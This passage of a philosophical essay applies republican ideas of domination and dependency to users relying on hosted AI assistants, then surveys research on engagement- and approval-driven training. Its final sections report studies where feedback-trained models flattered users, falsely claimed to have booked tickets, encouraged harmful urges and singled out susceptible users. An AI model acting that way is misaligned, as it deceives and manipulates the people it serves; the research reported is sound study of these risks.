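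Exit cost puts the same idea into figures. Suppose the assistant is worth £300 a month to the shop owner after she has paid its fee. In the first month, writing her own letters would have been worth £260 to her, so she would have lost £40 a month by leaving. After two years, her own letters are worth only £100, so she would lose £200. If she has no other option, £200 is also roughly the largest monthly fee increase she would accept. If a rival then offers an assistant worth £280 to her, her exit cost drops to £20 a month plus the trouble of moving, even though her writing has not improved. She still depends on having some assistant, but much less on this provider.

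Attachment to one system would remove the protection that rival systems offer against dependency. If a widower wants only the AI companion he has, a dozen equally good rivals would not make it easier for him to leave.

Like the republicans, Emerson treats power as something that can exist unused and that shows only when A demands something B would rather refuse. He also points out that dependence runs in both directions. The provider depends on the shop owner for her fee, but it has millions of other customers, so her power over it is tiny. When two parties depend on each other equally, their power over each other does not cancel out and may still be strong.

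When a powerful party makes demands, the weaker one may learn to mind them less, which Emerson calls "cost reduction". The shop owner might pay the higher fee and decide that she had never enjoyed planning stock anyway. She would feel better but be just as exposed to the next demand. To change the balance of power, she could care less about what the assistant supplies, find other ways to get it (for example, by practising her letters), become a customer the provider values more, or join with other users so that the provider could not easily replace them all.

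Lovett includes a version of this idea in his definition of domination. As Blunt (2015) restates it in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, one party dominates another when they have a social relationship with unequal power, and the weaker party depends on the stronger and cannot check the stronger party's power. The weaker party is dependent if leaving would be an unreasonable burden, even if she could do it. Lovett measures this by the burden she expects. A shop owner who wrongly believed that she could not cope alone would therefore be dependent, and a provider could increase her dependency just by persuading her that she needed it.

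People outside a relationship can make it harder to leave. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, give the example of nineteenth-century employers who made wives more dependent on their husbands by refusing to hire women. Similarly, if the shop owner's suppliers began to accept orders only through one company's assistant, she would become more dependent on it even if that company did nothing to her.

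### Depending on things and on persons

Emerson's parties are people or groups, so a calculator gains no power over anyone, however badly its owner needs it. Two centuries earlier, Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew a similar distinction in *Emile, or Education* (1762), about the upbringing of an imaginary boy. He argues that dependence on things, which comes from nature, does not make anyone less free, while dependence on people, which comes from society, corrupts master and slave alike. The tutor should therefore keep the boy dependent on things alone. If the boy breaks his bedroom window, he should sleep in the draught. When he cries for nothing, the tutor stays away until he stops and then comes at once, so that the boy gains nothing by crying.

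Republicans accept much of this contrast. Weather and disease can ruin a person's life, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they dominate people only metaphorically, because a complaint of domination is a complaint against other people.

A calculator is plainly a thing. Its owner may forget how to do long division and be embarrassed when the battery dies, but the manufacturer cannot change the calculator's answers after she buys it. Any other calculator would do just as well.

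A downloaded model, like the one imagined earlier on a computer in the back of the shop, is nearly as much a thing as a calculator, provided that the software has no hidden connection to its maker. Unlike a calculator, which gives the one correct answer, the model gives advice that its maker may have shaped before she downloaded it. If the maker trained it to favour one wholesaler, her copy would keep doing so, but the maker could not adapt the bias to her later circumstances or threaten her with a new one.

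Someone using a hosted assistant, which runs on the provider's computers, types a request and gets an answer, usually without another human being involved. But people at the company can change the answers, the price or the terms whenever they like, so anyone who depends on the assistant also depends on them. The tutor in Rousseau's *Emile* had a similar hold over his pupil. He secretly arranged the boy's surroundings and let him believe he was his own master, so the boy thought he depended on things when he really depended on the tutor.

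Green draws the line elsewhere, between needing fire or electricity, which he accepts, and needing machines for intelligence. He worries that people will go on choosing their ends but lose any grasp of the means, like children whose parents see to everything. When we delegate a job to another person, he notes, at least somebody still knows how to do it. This is a good reason to worry about deskilling across a whole society. But the contrast is not a good guide to power over users, because electricity also comes from companies that could cut people off. Customers can usually treat electricity as a thing, without worrying about the company behind it, because there are rival suppliers or because the law limits what a supplier may do to them.

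Rousseau thought that if laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, dependence on people would become like dependence on things. Similarly, depending on an AI provider would be more like depending on a calculator if the provider could not change its terms or secretly alter its advice, even if the software and machines were the same.

### When depending on others is good

Everyone depends on others for much of life, so dependency need not be a misfortune. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that people learn to reason for themselves only because others first look after and teach them, and that even as adults they need friends to correct their mistakes. Caring for someone can also make the carer dependent. Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, describes Eva Kittay's idea of "nested dependencies". For example, a child depends on her parents,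 who may then depend on the state for an income while they look after her.

Philosophers of care and disability, some of whose essays appear in *Vulnerability* (Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, 2013), treat dependence as a normal part of human life. A wheelchair user needs someone to build a ramp, and her colleagues need someone to build the stairs, but people tend to notice only her need. A blind man who used to ask a neighbour to read his post might now use an assistant, which lets him read his letters in private, at any hour, without owing anyone a favour. He would lose a great deal if he lost the assistant, so his exit cost is high. The sensible response to that is to make the service secure, because he cannot reduce his dependency by practising reading print.

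The shop owner's choice was between depending on a neighbour and depending on a provider. Cockburn reports that Carole Pateman made the same point about women and the welfare state: many could choose only between dependence on a husband and dependence on the state. He also reports Marion Smiley's criticism that people debating welfare infer a dependent character from the fact that someone receives support. People discussing AI can easily make the same inference, but the shop owner may have become dependent through a series of sensible decisions, without any weakness of will.

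This argument does not show that every dependency is harmless. MacIntyre's teachers leave their pupils better able to think, whereas the shop owner has become less able to run her business without help. The blind man may have escaped his neighbour's moods but become subject to a company's arbitrary decisions instead.

The political theorist Robert Goodin thought dependency was acceptable in some relationships and dangerous in others. Writing on the welfare state in the 1980s, he argued that a dependency becomes exploitable when four conditions hold together: the relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs what the stronger supplies, she can get it only from that supplier, and the supplier has discretion over whether and how to provide it. Removing any one of these conditions would protect her.

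Goodin defends the welfare state mainly on the grounds that it can limit discretion over help. In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, he argues that what politicians call self-reliance usually means relying on one's family. A family necessarily has discretion over the help it gives, whereas officials who administer welfare rights need not have any. A claimant who meets the rules can demand her money, but an adult son who needs help with the rent depends on his family's goodwill. By the same reasoning, a law that entitled the blind man to his reading service would make his dependency much safer without reducing his need for it.

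The shop owner's case meets some of Goodin's conditions more clearly than others. The provider is far stronger than she is and has wide discretion. Whether she needs the assistant depends on how badly the shop would do without it. Whether this provider is her only source depends on what rivals it has and whether she can take her records with her. She could be deeply deskilled and still safe from exploitation if several providers competed for her business and she could switch between them in an afternoon.

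Goodin (1985) also thinks that dependency creates duties. He argues in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* that we have special responsibilities to family, friends and clients because they are vulnerable to us, not because we promised them anything. If he is right, the provider could owe the shop owner some protection even though its contract promised none. The provider can't easily object that she chose to become vulnerable by using its product so much, because she made that choice one letter at a time and the provider was better placed than she was to foresee where it might lead.

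### Four combinations

Dependency and domination can occur together, separately or not at all.

| | Nobody has uncontrolled power over the person | Someone has uncontrolled power over the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Not dependent** | A clerk uses a calculator for sums that she can do on paper | A man occasionally asks a hosted assistant about insurance and could easily ask elsewhere, but its provider can secretly slant the advice |
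| **Dependent** | The shop owner can no longer plan her orders without a downloaded model that nobody else can alter or withdraw | The shop owner can no longer plan her orders without a hosted assistant that its provider can change at will |

The man who asks about insurance is the most disputed case. He could leave without losing anything, so he does not meet Lovett's dependency condition. This seems to imply that, on Lovett's account, the provider does not dominate him. The condition is wider than dependency in the everyday sense, because it concerns how much the weaker party would lose by leaving the relationship, whether or not he relies on the stronger party for anything useful. A robbery victim, for example, meets it while held at gunpoint.

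Yet Lovett and Pettit, writing together, define domination without mentioning dependency. By their definition, the provider dominates the man, though only over a few choices. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* takes a similar view of work, arguing that capitalists dominate workers even when the workers could easily leave a firm or live without a job. A natural objection is that someone who can leave without losing anything need not obey. This is convincing when the boss gives an open order, but much less so when the interference is secret, because the man will not leave over slanted advice that he takes to be honest.

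Having both problems is worse than having either alone. With the downloaded model, the shop owner could lose her livelihood if her computer failed, but nobody could use that to extract money from her. The man could lose money through slanted advice, but once he found out, he could leave without losing anything more. With the hosted assistant, the provider can push the shop owner until staying is worse for her than leaving, and no outside check stops it sooner. The provider could also make leaving harder, for instance by complicating the export of her records. If it slanted its advice towards one wholesaler, she would be less likely to notice than two years earlier, because she has lost the habit of comparing wholesalers herself.

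## Whether it is a harm when the person is content and nothing goes wrong

A republican would say that the shop owner has something to complain about even if she is pleased with the provider's assistant and the provider never takes advantage of her.

1. A person has a complaint if her choices stand at another's pleasure, meaning that she can make them only for as long as someone else is willing to let her.
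2. A high exit cost, together with a provider's uncontrolled power, puts a user's choices at the provider's pleasure.
3. The user's contentment does not cancel the complaint.

So the shop owner has a complaint, although no visible harm has occurred.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but two people who accept the whole argument could still disagree about whether she has also been harmed.

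### Complaints without losses

Premise 1 would be false if every complaint required a loss, but the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives a counterexample to that requirement. While you are at work, a stranger lets himself into your house, naps in your bed and leaves. He damages nothing, and you never find out. On the comparative account of harm, he has not harmed you, because you are as well off as if he had slept somewhere else. Yet he has plainly wronged you, because he made a decision about who sleeps in your house that was yours to make.

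Unlike the trespasser, the provider in the story has only had the power to act, so a closer parallel would be a stranger who has a copy of your front-door key and never uses it. Most people who learned of such a key would want it back, even if nothing had gone missing. But they might want it back only because he could use it tomorrow, which is how critics of republicanism would explain their reaction.

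Pettit gives a similar example of an employer who has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit thinks the worker has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with the employer's permission.

Premise 1 is too broad. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, asks whether a similar view implies that professional baseball players are unfree to play for their teams, since they can keep playing only while the owners want them to. A dinner guest can also stay only while her host wants her to, and she has no complaint about it. Republicans can answer by restricting the premise to the basic liberties, which include managing one's own affairs but not getting a letter written in two minutes. The shop owner's complaint then has to be about her control over the business.

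Someone can make this complaint without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Pettit notes that a husband or employer may have a dominating power he wishes he did not have. His wife or worker would have little to blame him for, but could still ask for a change in the law. Similarly, the shop owner might think everyone at the company has behaved well and still want a contract she could enforce.

### When leaving costs too much

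Premise 2 is partly empirical, and it is false of many users. Early on, leaving would have cost the shop owner only £40 a month, compared with £200 after two years, so her choices were hardly subject to anyone else's will. The argument also doesn't apply to the many software engineers who expected to manage without AI with little trouble, however often they use it.

It applies better to people who use a system for something they cannot easily do without. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, a paper on what AI systems must do to count as helping people, London and Heidari (2023) compare such reliance with illness or a natural disaster. They argue that all of these are high-stakes situations because they put a person's basic freedoms or most important plans at risk. Someone who relies on an AI system for tasks that are critical to her plans is vulnerable to every fault in it and to the firm that runs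 it. For example, as job openings move to online platforms, the firms that control the platforms could demand more and more personal information from applicants by threatening to lock them out.

The shop owner agreed to the provider's terms, but people can agree to an arrangement that leaves them in someone else's power. A tenant agrees to let her landlord keep a key to her flat, and this is tolerable because rules limit when he may come in and she can take him to court if he breaks them. If she had agreed that he could come in whenever he liked, her agreement would explain how he got that power but would not limit it. The shop owner also agreed when leaving would have cost her little, and she has never had to decide whether she would accept the same terms with £200 a month at stake.

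### The prisoner who likes his cell

Premise 3 rests on an argument that Berlin began and Pettit extended. Berlin objected to Hobbes that if freedom were getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell.

Pettit thinks Berlin's argument should be taken further. Suppose the prisoner still wants to leave and charms the jailer into unlocking the door. Every option is now open, so on Berlin's view the prisoner is free. But he can leave only as long as the jailer likes him. Pettit calls this "liberation by ingratiation" (quoted in Moen 2023, *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*) and finds it no more believable than liberation by adaptation.

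This matters whenever a provider judges a system by its users' satisfaction. Satisfaction depends on how well what people get matches what they want, so it can rise because the assistant does more of what the shop owner wants or because she has come to want what it does. If she used to enjoy choosing her own stock and now prefers to have it chosen for her, her ratings may be higher than ever. The provider can't tell from a thumbs-up which of these changes happened. Pettit suggests that the only people who still share Hobbes's view of freedom may be economists who, as Amartya Sen has argued, fail to distinguish freedom of choice from the satisfaction of preferences. A provider that took high ratings as evidence of its users' freedom would be making the same mistake.

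With assistants, the charm usually goes the other way, from the company to the user. The shop owner has no reason to flatter the company, but the company may gain if its assistant flatters her. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic version of ChatGPT, but their approval reflected how pleasant the conversations were and not the company's power over them, which was the same with either version.

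Pettit's argument shows that contentment is poor evidence of freedom, but premises 1 and 2 still have to establish that a contented user is unfree.

A user who has thought the matter through is a harder case. Suppose the shop owner reads the terms, understands that the provider could double her fee, and decides that the arrangement is still the best one for her. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to Kramer and other critics leaves him with a dilemma, and that one way out is to concede that domination does not limit a person's freedom if she regards it as consistent with her best interests. Pettit's early account does not imply this concession. Although it defined arbitrary power by reference to the interests that people avow, it also required that something force the powerful party to track those interests, and nothing forces this provider to.

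Even so, her considered approval seems to weaken her complaint in a way that contentment alone does not, because she has taken the risk knowingly. But approval counts most when a person can withdraw it, and withdrawing it now would cost her five times as much as in the first month.

### Whether power matters only as a probability

Kramer and his fellow critic Ian Carter think republicans have noticed something real but misdescribed it. On their view, which its defenders call pure negative freedom, a person is free to do something if nobody prevents her from doing it. Another party's power over her matters because of what it is likely to prevent her from doing.

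Their reply to the charming prisoner depends on a distinction between particular freedoms and overall freedom. Moen retells Kramer's example of Barry, a large bully who stops Ernest from eating an apple, then lets him eat it after he grovels for a while. Pettit charged that, if freedom is the absence of interference, Ernest has made himself freer by grovelling. Kramer denies this. Ernest was free from the beginning to eat the apple later if he grovelled first, so grovelling gained him no new freedom. He was never free to eat it and spend the intervening time as he liked. A person's overall freedom depends largely on how many combinations of actions are open to her, and Barry closes off a great many.

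Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain that liberals weigh each possible interference by the chance that it would happen if the person tried to act. Suppose the shop owner wants to criticise the provider in public and keep her account. She has lost the freedom to do both if the provider would close every critic's account, but she has lost very little of it if the provider would close one critic's account in a hundred.

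This deals well with the flatterer and the frightened slave. The remaining disagreement concerns power that exists but that nobody is going to use, as with Kramer's gentle giant. Kramer also describes a powerful recluse who is so diffident that there is almost no chance he will exploit anyone, and whose neighbours do not adjust their behaviour to suit him. Kramer thinks that the recluse does not significantly reduce anyone's freedom, and that republicans are committed to saying he curtails it severely.

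Carter and Shnayderman add that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever be free, because some group might always seize the state and gain absolute power over everyone. Pettit's distinction between power someone has and power someone might acquire is a good answer to the imagined coup, but it does not help with the recluse, who already has the power. If the law binds him, republicans can answer as they did about the giant. If he is above the law, they can say that his neighbours would have good reason to want it extended to him. That seems right, but the reason would surely be weak if everybody knew he would never hurt them.

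The Carter–Kramer view also has an awkward consequence, since it makes interference with a slave a matter of likelihood, and so a contingent fact. Goldwater reports that the view's defenders concede this. For Pettit, a slave is unfree by definition. Goldwater nevertheless sides with the liberals, arguing that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers another possibility, that liberals and republicans reach the same verdicts about people's freedom because domination and likely interference, though distinct, tend to occur together.

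In the shop owner's case they probably do occur together. A company that sells a service is quite unlike a recluse, since it has revenue to earn and its managers and owners change. Kramer himself, as Carter and Shnayderman quote him, thinks the best way to make the exercise of oppressive powers unlikely is typically to stop people from accumulating them. Moen goes further, arguing that the laws people need in order to pass Pettit's eyeball test are practically indistinguishable from those that would promote pure negative freedom. A republican who wanted stronger protection would have to accept more rules, which would prevent people from doing some things they could otherwise do.

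The two views still differ about trust. If the provider appoints a scrupulous new chief executive, and everyone rightly expects her to treat users well, then on the Carter–Kramer view the users' position has improved, perhaps so much that they no longer have a complaint. On Pettit's view, their complaint is unchanged, although he would accept that they have less to worry about. The recluse example suggests, against Pettit, that how serious a complaint about power is should depend largely on how likely the power is to be used. This is compatible with Premise 1, because a complaint can be genuine but slight. But the shop owner then has a strong complaint only if there is a real chance that the provider will use its power, and she knows too little about the company's plans to estimate that chance well.

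### Whether a well-served user has lost anything

Welfarists think that what ultimately matters is how well people's lives go. The shop owner has her evenings back, the shop is doing well, and she is happy. If the provider never exploits her, a welfarist will say that she has lost nothing and that it would be foolish to spend money protecting her from a loss that never happens.

Welfarists can discount satisfaction that depends on ignorance or on lowered hopes, such as that of a prisoner who learns to like his cell. They can also say that the risk of a price rise makes the person worse off now, just as an uninsured house is worse to own than an insured one even if it never burns down. Once they have accounted for both, they see nothing left to complain about.

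They can also answer Ripstein. A strict rule against entering other people's houses makes nearly everyone safer and calmer, even though some breaches do no damage. On this view, the trespasser's nap is wrong because it breaks a useful rule. This is a reasonable defence of having the rule, but it slightly misdescribes the grievance. If you found out about the nap, you would object that a stranger had been in your bed, without thinking about the general benefits of property law.

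London and Heidari offer another way of resisting the welfarist. Their model comes from the capability approach of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be. In the model, a person achieves a way of living, b, by using her resources, x, in the light of her own characteristics, c, and the conditions of her society, s:

b = f(x; s, c)

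The function f stands for how she chooses to use what she has. Her freedom is the set of all values of b she could reach. London and Heidari judge these by her considered values rather than her momentary wants, and they refuse to combine those values into one score. A person may care about both her income and running her own shop, yet have no rate at which she would exchange one for the other.

Suppose we rate the best life available to the shop owner on income and on running the shop herself. Before she had the assistant, she could manage a 5 for income and a 7 for running the shop. After two years with it, the best she can do is a 9 and a 4. The total has risen from 12 to 13, so a welfarist who measures her life by the total will see an improvement. But she no longer has any option that is at least as good as her old life in both respects. Her treatment therefore fails London and Heidari's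 condition for treating someone permissibly, which is that for each of the best lives open to her beforehand, she must afterwards have one that is at least as good by every value she holds.

A welfarist might answer that she is glad of the exchange. That answer would be strong if someone had offered her the exchange and she had accepted, but she only ever accepted help with the next task. It would also be strong if she had never cared much about making the decisions herself, because then the second rating would not belong in the calculation and nothing in the model would count as a loss.

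The model is less useful for explaining how such losses happen. London and Heidari recognise that practice builds abilities, as when an adult learns to read a second language. But they treat a person's characteristics as fixed while she interacts with an AI system, and leave out how her actions and abilities affect each other over a lifetime. One of their examples of meaningful assistance is a small-business owner who uses generative AI to build web pages and write marketing material. Like the letter-by-letter comparison of harm, their test would show a benefit in each such task but not the loss of ability over two years.

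The model also leaves out power that nobody uses. While the provider behaves well, the shop owner has at least as many ways of living open to her as before. The set includes everything she can do, without distinguishing the things she can do only because the provider allows them.

So the welfarist seems right about some users. Someone who has lost no ability she values and faces no real risk from her provider has not been harmed in the ordinary comparative sense. She may still have a complaint, as the owner of the house did, but it would be reasonable to weigh it against what it would take to put things right. The shop owner's fallback, however, is worth £160 a month less to her than it was, and she may have lost a part of her work that she cared about, so even a welfarist has reason to look at her case again.

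### How domination differs from other wrongs

London and Heidari contrast real assistance with five ways of failing to provide it: unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. They discuss manipulation mainly under exploitation, not as a category of its own. There they mention "dark patterns", designs that steer people towards choices that suit the company, sometimes without telling them anything false. Pettit treats manipulation as a way of misrepresenting a person's options.

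Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good, and London and Heidari think it is occasionally justified. If you know a friend wants to go uptown, but she is so absorbed in talking to you that she steps onto a downtown train, they argue that you may pull her off it. You know what she would choose if she were paying attention, she is missing a fact, there is no time to tell her, and a tug on the hand is a minor intrusion compared with going the wrong way. An assistant that silently left risky suppliers off the shop owner's list would not meet these conditions, because it could have warned her.

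Coercion works through force, or through a threat to make someone worse off that the other party has no right to make. Deception works by controlling what a person knows. Exploitation, unlike paternalism, aims to benefit someone other than the person whose choice it influences. On some accounts that London and Heidari discuss, an offer may exploit a person even if she accepts it freely, with full information, and gains from it, if the other side takes an unfair share.

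| Wrong | How it might happen to the shop owner | Whether it can occur without visible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The provider threatens to delete her records unless she withdraws a bad review | Hardly ever, because a threat works only if she notices it, and then she has something to complain of |
| Deception | The assistant conceals that a wholesaler pays for its recommendation | Yes, if that wholesaler is as good as the others and she never finds out |
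| Manipulation | The assistant always describes the sponsored wholesaler first and most warmly, without saying anything false | Yes, and she could read every word without spotting it |
| Unjustified paternalism | The assistant leaves risky suppliers off her list without telling her | Yes, if the suppliers it leaves would have let her down |
| Exploitation | The provider uses her letters to improve a product that it sells to her competitors, and gives her no fair return | Yes, because she still gains from the service and may not know what a fair return would be |
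| Domination, in Pettit's sense | The provider could do any of these things and nothing effective would stop it | Yes, even if it never does any of them |

London and Heidari use "domination" differently, to mean that one party has enough power over another's information or circumstances that she will do what it wants, whether or not that fits her own values. Paternalism and exploitation are both forms of it. Their example is someone who controls what a social media platform shows its users and spreads misinformation to win support for a political movement. Although they define domination as having this power, their account of what makes it wrong is mostly about using it. They say that domination breaches their conditions when the stronger party uses its influence to change what the weaker one chooses. By that standard, a provider that has never steered anyone has not yet breached those conditions,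 and we would need Pettit's account to explain why its users might object.

Deception, coercion and domination also require different evidence. An investigator who suspected deception could compare any payments from the wholesaler with what the assistant told the shop owner. Coercion would probably appear in the messages. Even a complete record of two years of good advice would reveal very little about whether there was domination in Pettit's sense. The investigator would need to read the contract, find out who can change the assistant and who could stop them, and work out how hard it would be for the shop owner to leave.

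## How training for approval and continued use produces dependency

Over two years, it became hard for the shop owner to leave the provider, although nobody at the company had planned this. A provider that trains its assistant on users' approval, or on how much they keep using it, can cause this just by trying to please users with every answer.

### The feedback loop

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean training that relies on people's immediate judgements of answers. The paper argues that short-term ratings will often reward answers that save a person mental effort, finish her task sooner or make her feel more capable, while revealing little about how the answers affect her abilities. If the shop owner asks for help with a letter about a late delivery, a finished letter saves her more effort than a question about what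 she wants to say, so she will probably rate the letter higher. Training will then make finished letters more likely.

Answers that remove doubt can do well for the same reason. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant about a possible partner's mixed signals. The assistant can comfort them by saying the other person is probably just busy. This answer is fine once, so rating it on its own would not penalise it, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation.

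Someone whose assistant writes her letters gets less practice at writing, so writing them herself becomes a worse alternative. Switching to another assistant can also become less attractive. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) points out that a person who has spent years with one assistant would have to teach a new one her preferences from the beginning. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people who get emotional support from an assistant that is always available can become less willing to go back to friends, because friends are sometimes busy or difficult and returning to them seems harder. According to the paper, this can happen to ordinary users as well as heavy ones.

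Each of these changes makes it harder for her to stop using the assistant, and she uses it more because its advantage over her alternatives has grown. More use gives the provider more ratings and conversations to train on, and these come disproportionately from people who like finished letters, since those who wanted something else are more likely to have left.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes the same loop for flattery. Across the 11 leading models studied, assistants affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. Flattery makes users trust an assistant and return to it, so developers have little reason to curb the flattery. Users' good ratings can then make the next version more flattering. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that users rated real conversations higher when those conversations had more potential to disempower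 them.

A well-meaning provider can still make users dependent if it measures the wrong thing. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) analyses an idealised company that wants to maximise both its own gain and the public's benefit. The company must estimate that benefit, and if the estimate is wrong, it will probably choose a design that leaves people worse off than the best one available. In the cases the paper analyses mathematically, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A small error therefore does very little damage, but leaving a user's skill out of the estimate is more than a small error if she needs that skill later.

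Training is only one cause of dependency, as Denton and colleagues acknowledge. When AI lets everyone work faster, employers and customers may come to expect that pace, and AI then becomes necessary rather than just convenient. If the shop owner's suppliers got used to replies within the hour, she would find it harder to go back to writing her own letters, no matter how the provider had trained the assistant.

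### A numerical illustration

A small model with invented numbers shows how these steps fit together. The shop owner's skill lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.6, which is also the value of a letter she writes alone. The assistant can help in two ways. If it writes the letter for her, the letter is worth 1.0, but her skill falls to 0.9 times what it was. If it coaches her, the letter is worth only 0.8, but her skill rises by a tenth of the gap between its present level and 1. After n letters, her skill is

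0.6 × 0.9^n if the assistant writes for her

1 − 0.4 × 0.9^n if the assistant coaches her

The exit cost per letter is 1.0 minus her skill, because leaving means giving up a letter worth 1.0 and writing one herself.

| | At the start | After ten letters written for her | After ten coached letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Total value of the ten letters | | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Exit cost per letter | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

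Training that scores each letter separately will always favour writing the letter for her, because that scores 1.0 rather than 0.8 and her skill does not affect the score.

The exit cost also shows how far the provider could worsen the service before she would do better to leave. After ten letters written for her, the provider could cut the quality, or add charges and annoyances, until each letter was worth barely more than 0.21 to her, and she would still do better to stay. After ten coached letters, she would leave once the value fell below 0.86. If she could switch to a good rival, the provider could worsen the service much less before she left, as in the earlier example of the monthly fee.

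Successful coaching also removes the need for the coach, which is a problem for a provider that wants her to keep coming back. After seven coached letters her skill reaches 0.81, so she would now write a better letter alone than with the coach.

It might seem obvious that the shop owner should prefer coaching, but in this model she often shouldn't. Suppose she needs ten more letters and her skill stays where it is. Each letter is worth 1.0 if the assistant is still there to write it, and only as much as her skill if the provider has withdrawn it. If p is the chance that the provider withdraws the assistant before these ten letters, the expected value of all twenty is

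written for her: 10 + 10 × [(1 − p) × 1.0 + p × 0.21], or about 20 − 7.9p

coached: 8 + 10 × [(1 − p) × 1.0 + p × 0.86], or about 18 − 1.4p

Having the assistant write for her gives more total value unless p, the chance of withdrawal, exceeds about 0.31, which would be high for a popular service over so short a period. This supports the welfarist who thinks the shop owner made a good bargain. Caosun and Aral studied a more general version of the choice in *The Augmentation Trap* (2026). Singh, Ghosh and Dai explain in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) that Caosun and Aral's model shows that even someone who looks ahead can rationally use AI in a way that leads to lasting skill loss.

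The provider could also stay and worsen the service as far as it can, which would make each letter worth about 0.21 to her, the same as if it had left. The 31% threshold therefore applies to the combined chance of either happening. It depends heavily on the assumptions. If she needed twenty more letters instead of ten, the threshold would fall to about 15%. If each letter changed her skill half as fast, it would rise to about 50%, and it would also be higher if she could quickly get back into practice. The model includes only the value of the letters, not any value she places on being able to write them.

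The most doubtful assumption is that skill declines at all. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, so calculators may be more like the coach than the letter-writer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) makes a similar distinction between help that replaces a person's mental work and help that keeps her doing it. There is some evidence of skill loss with AI, but Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues conclude in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) that the early studies have not established a decline that persists after people stop using it. If the shop owner's skill came back after three or four letters, giving up the letter-writer would set her back only briefly.

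### When continued use is the goal

Meta made continued use an explicit goal for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers, describes these models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The two metrics were breadth, which depends on how many users chatted and on how many days, and depth, which measures how much those users engaged.

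Meta could not train on these figures directly, because there is no way to calculate from a reply how much longer people will go on chatting. Instead, it trained models to stand in for them. The main one was a preference model, based on paid annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Other models predicted what real users would do, and Meta used two of them to help select replies for training. One estimated the chance that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the other estimated the chance of a thumbs-up. Meta then released each new version of the chatbot to users and used their conversations to train the next.

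Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions and compared them with earlier ones in seven-day trials on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The other version reduced depth by 2.9%, even though the preference model rated its replies above the old version's about 71% of the time on prompts from real users. The developers concluded that they had over-optimised, and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. This check kept the preference model in line with engagement but could not measure whether engagement was good for users.

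The results also do not show that anyone became dependent. People also spend more time with a character that has become funnier or better at staying in its role, and a seven-day trial would not distinguish this from a growing inability to stop. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) raises a similar question about people who use only one assistant. They may have chosen the best product or may be locked in, and a provider that looks only at usage cannot tell which.

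Continued use is an especially poor measure of success in mental health support, where a good therapist hopes her patients will eventually need her less. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. They interviewed all of them over six months, and some participants also kept diaries for four weeks or joined focus groups. Most had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails, and had gradually begun confiding in the chatbot without deciding to. One realised this only when they wondered why a conversation had been so upsetting.

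Many of them had few alternatives to begin with. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Others had friends but did not want to burden them. The chatbots did help, for example by responding immediately and giving them a way to put their feelings into words. But participants also described becoming dependent and hearing only their own side of a conflict, and some kept using the chatbots although they knew the risks. Stopping was hard for them mainly because they had little other support, whereas it became harder for the shop owner because she lost a skill.

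Vecchione and colleagues partly blame features that they trace to optimisation for engagement, including constant availability, validation by default and the lack of natural stopping points. The interviews are good evidence of the drift and the scarcity, but they cannot show that training for engagement caused the drift. A chatbot designed purely for its users' benefit might also be available at three in the morning, and lonely people might come to rely on it too. The researchers make a stronger case that a company should not treat return visits from people with nowhere else to go as a sign that it is serving them well.

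### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest early experiment on what training for users' approval can do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

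One study trained an assistant in four settings where a bad answer could earn a good rating. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful urges such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage those urges. When a booking system failed, the assistant learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket, or to talk them out of the trip. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

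At first, every simulated user in these settings rewarded the harmful answers, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. The researchers reran that setting with only a small share of susceptible users. Even when 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful urges, while behaving properly with everyone else. Training had this result because an assistant can get high ratings from both groups only by treating them differently. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the effect did not depend on that hint.

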